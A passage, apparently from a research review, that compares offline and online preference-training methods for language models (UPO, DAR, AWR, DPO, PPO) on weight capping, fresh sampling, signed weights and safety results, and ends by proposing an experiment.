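These studies agree with Badrinath and colleagues that weighted likelihood can be stable without PPO's ratios. They also agree that the weights need some limit. AWR, *OGPO* and DAR cap the weights, while UPO limits its rewards instead. The length results also match, since neither UPO nor DAR made answers much longer.

The case for fresh samples is fairly strong. In He and colleagues' first experiment, moving DPO from offline to online training raised its mean win rate by 8.2 points and its harmlessness result by 5.6. Zhang and colleagues traced part of a similar gap to the separate preference model, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole gain. Fresh samples aren't sufficient either, since PPO trained on them and still did worse on helpfulness than both offline methods. No experiment has compared UPO with an on-policy method, so its results can't show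 how much it loses by staying offline.

The evidence on signed weights is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' signed method beat AWR on fresh samples, but DAR beat a signed version of its own objective. On fixed data, UPO had far fewer safety violations than DRO-V or aoPPO, both of which can lower the probability of responses. But those two methods learned preferences and safety from one combined reward, so the sign of the weights isn't the only difference. Offline PPO with preference labels alone scored 31.7% for overall quality, close to UPO's 32.3%. Negative weights evidently did no general harm there, and the safety scores probably explain more of UPO's lead on safety than the shape of its weights does.

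In DAR's first round, the current policy is still the starting model, so the ratio π₀/π_t is 1 and the weight is exp(A/β). With the auxiliary reward as the score and no rescaling or cap, this is UPO's weighted term on samples from the reference policy, the remedy suggested earlier for UPO's mismatched data. A developer could compare UPO trained this way with ordinary UPO to measure how much is lost by using the dataset instead. Adding more rounds would show how much it helps to keep the samples fresh.
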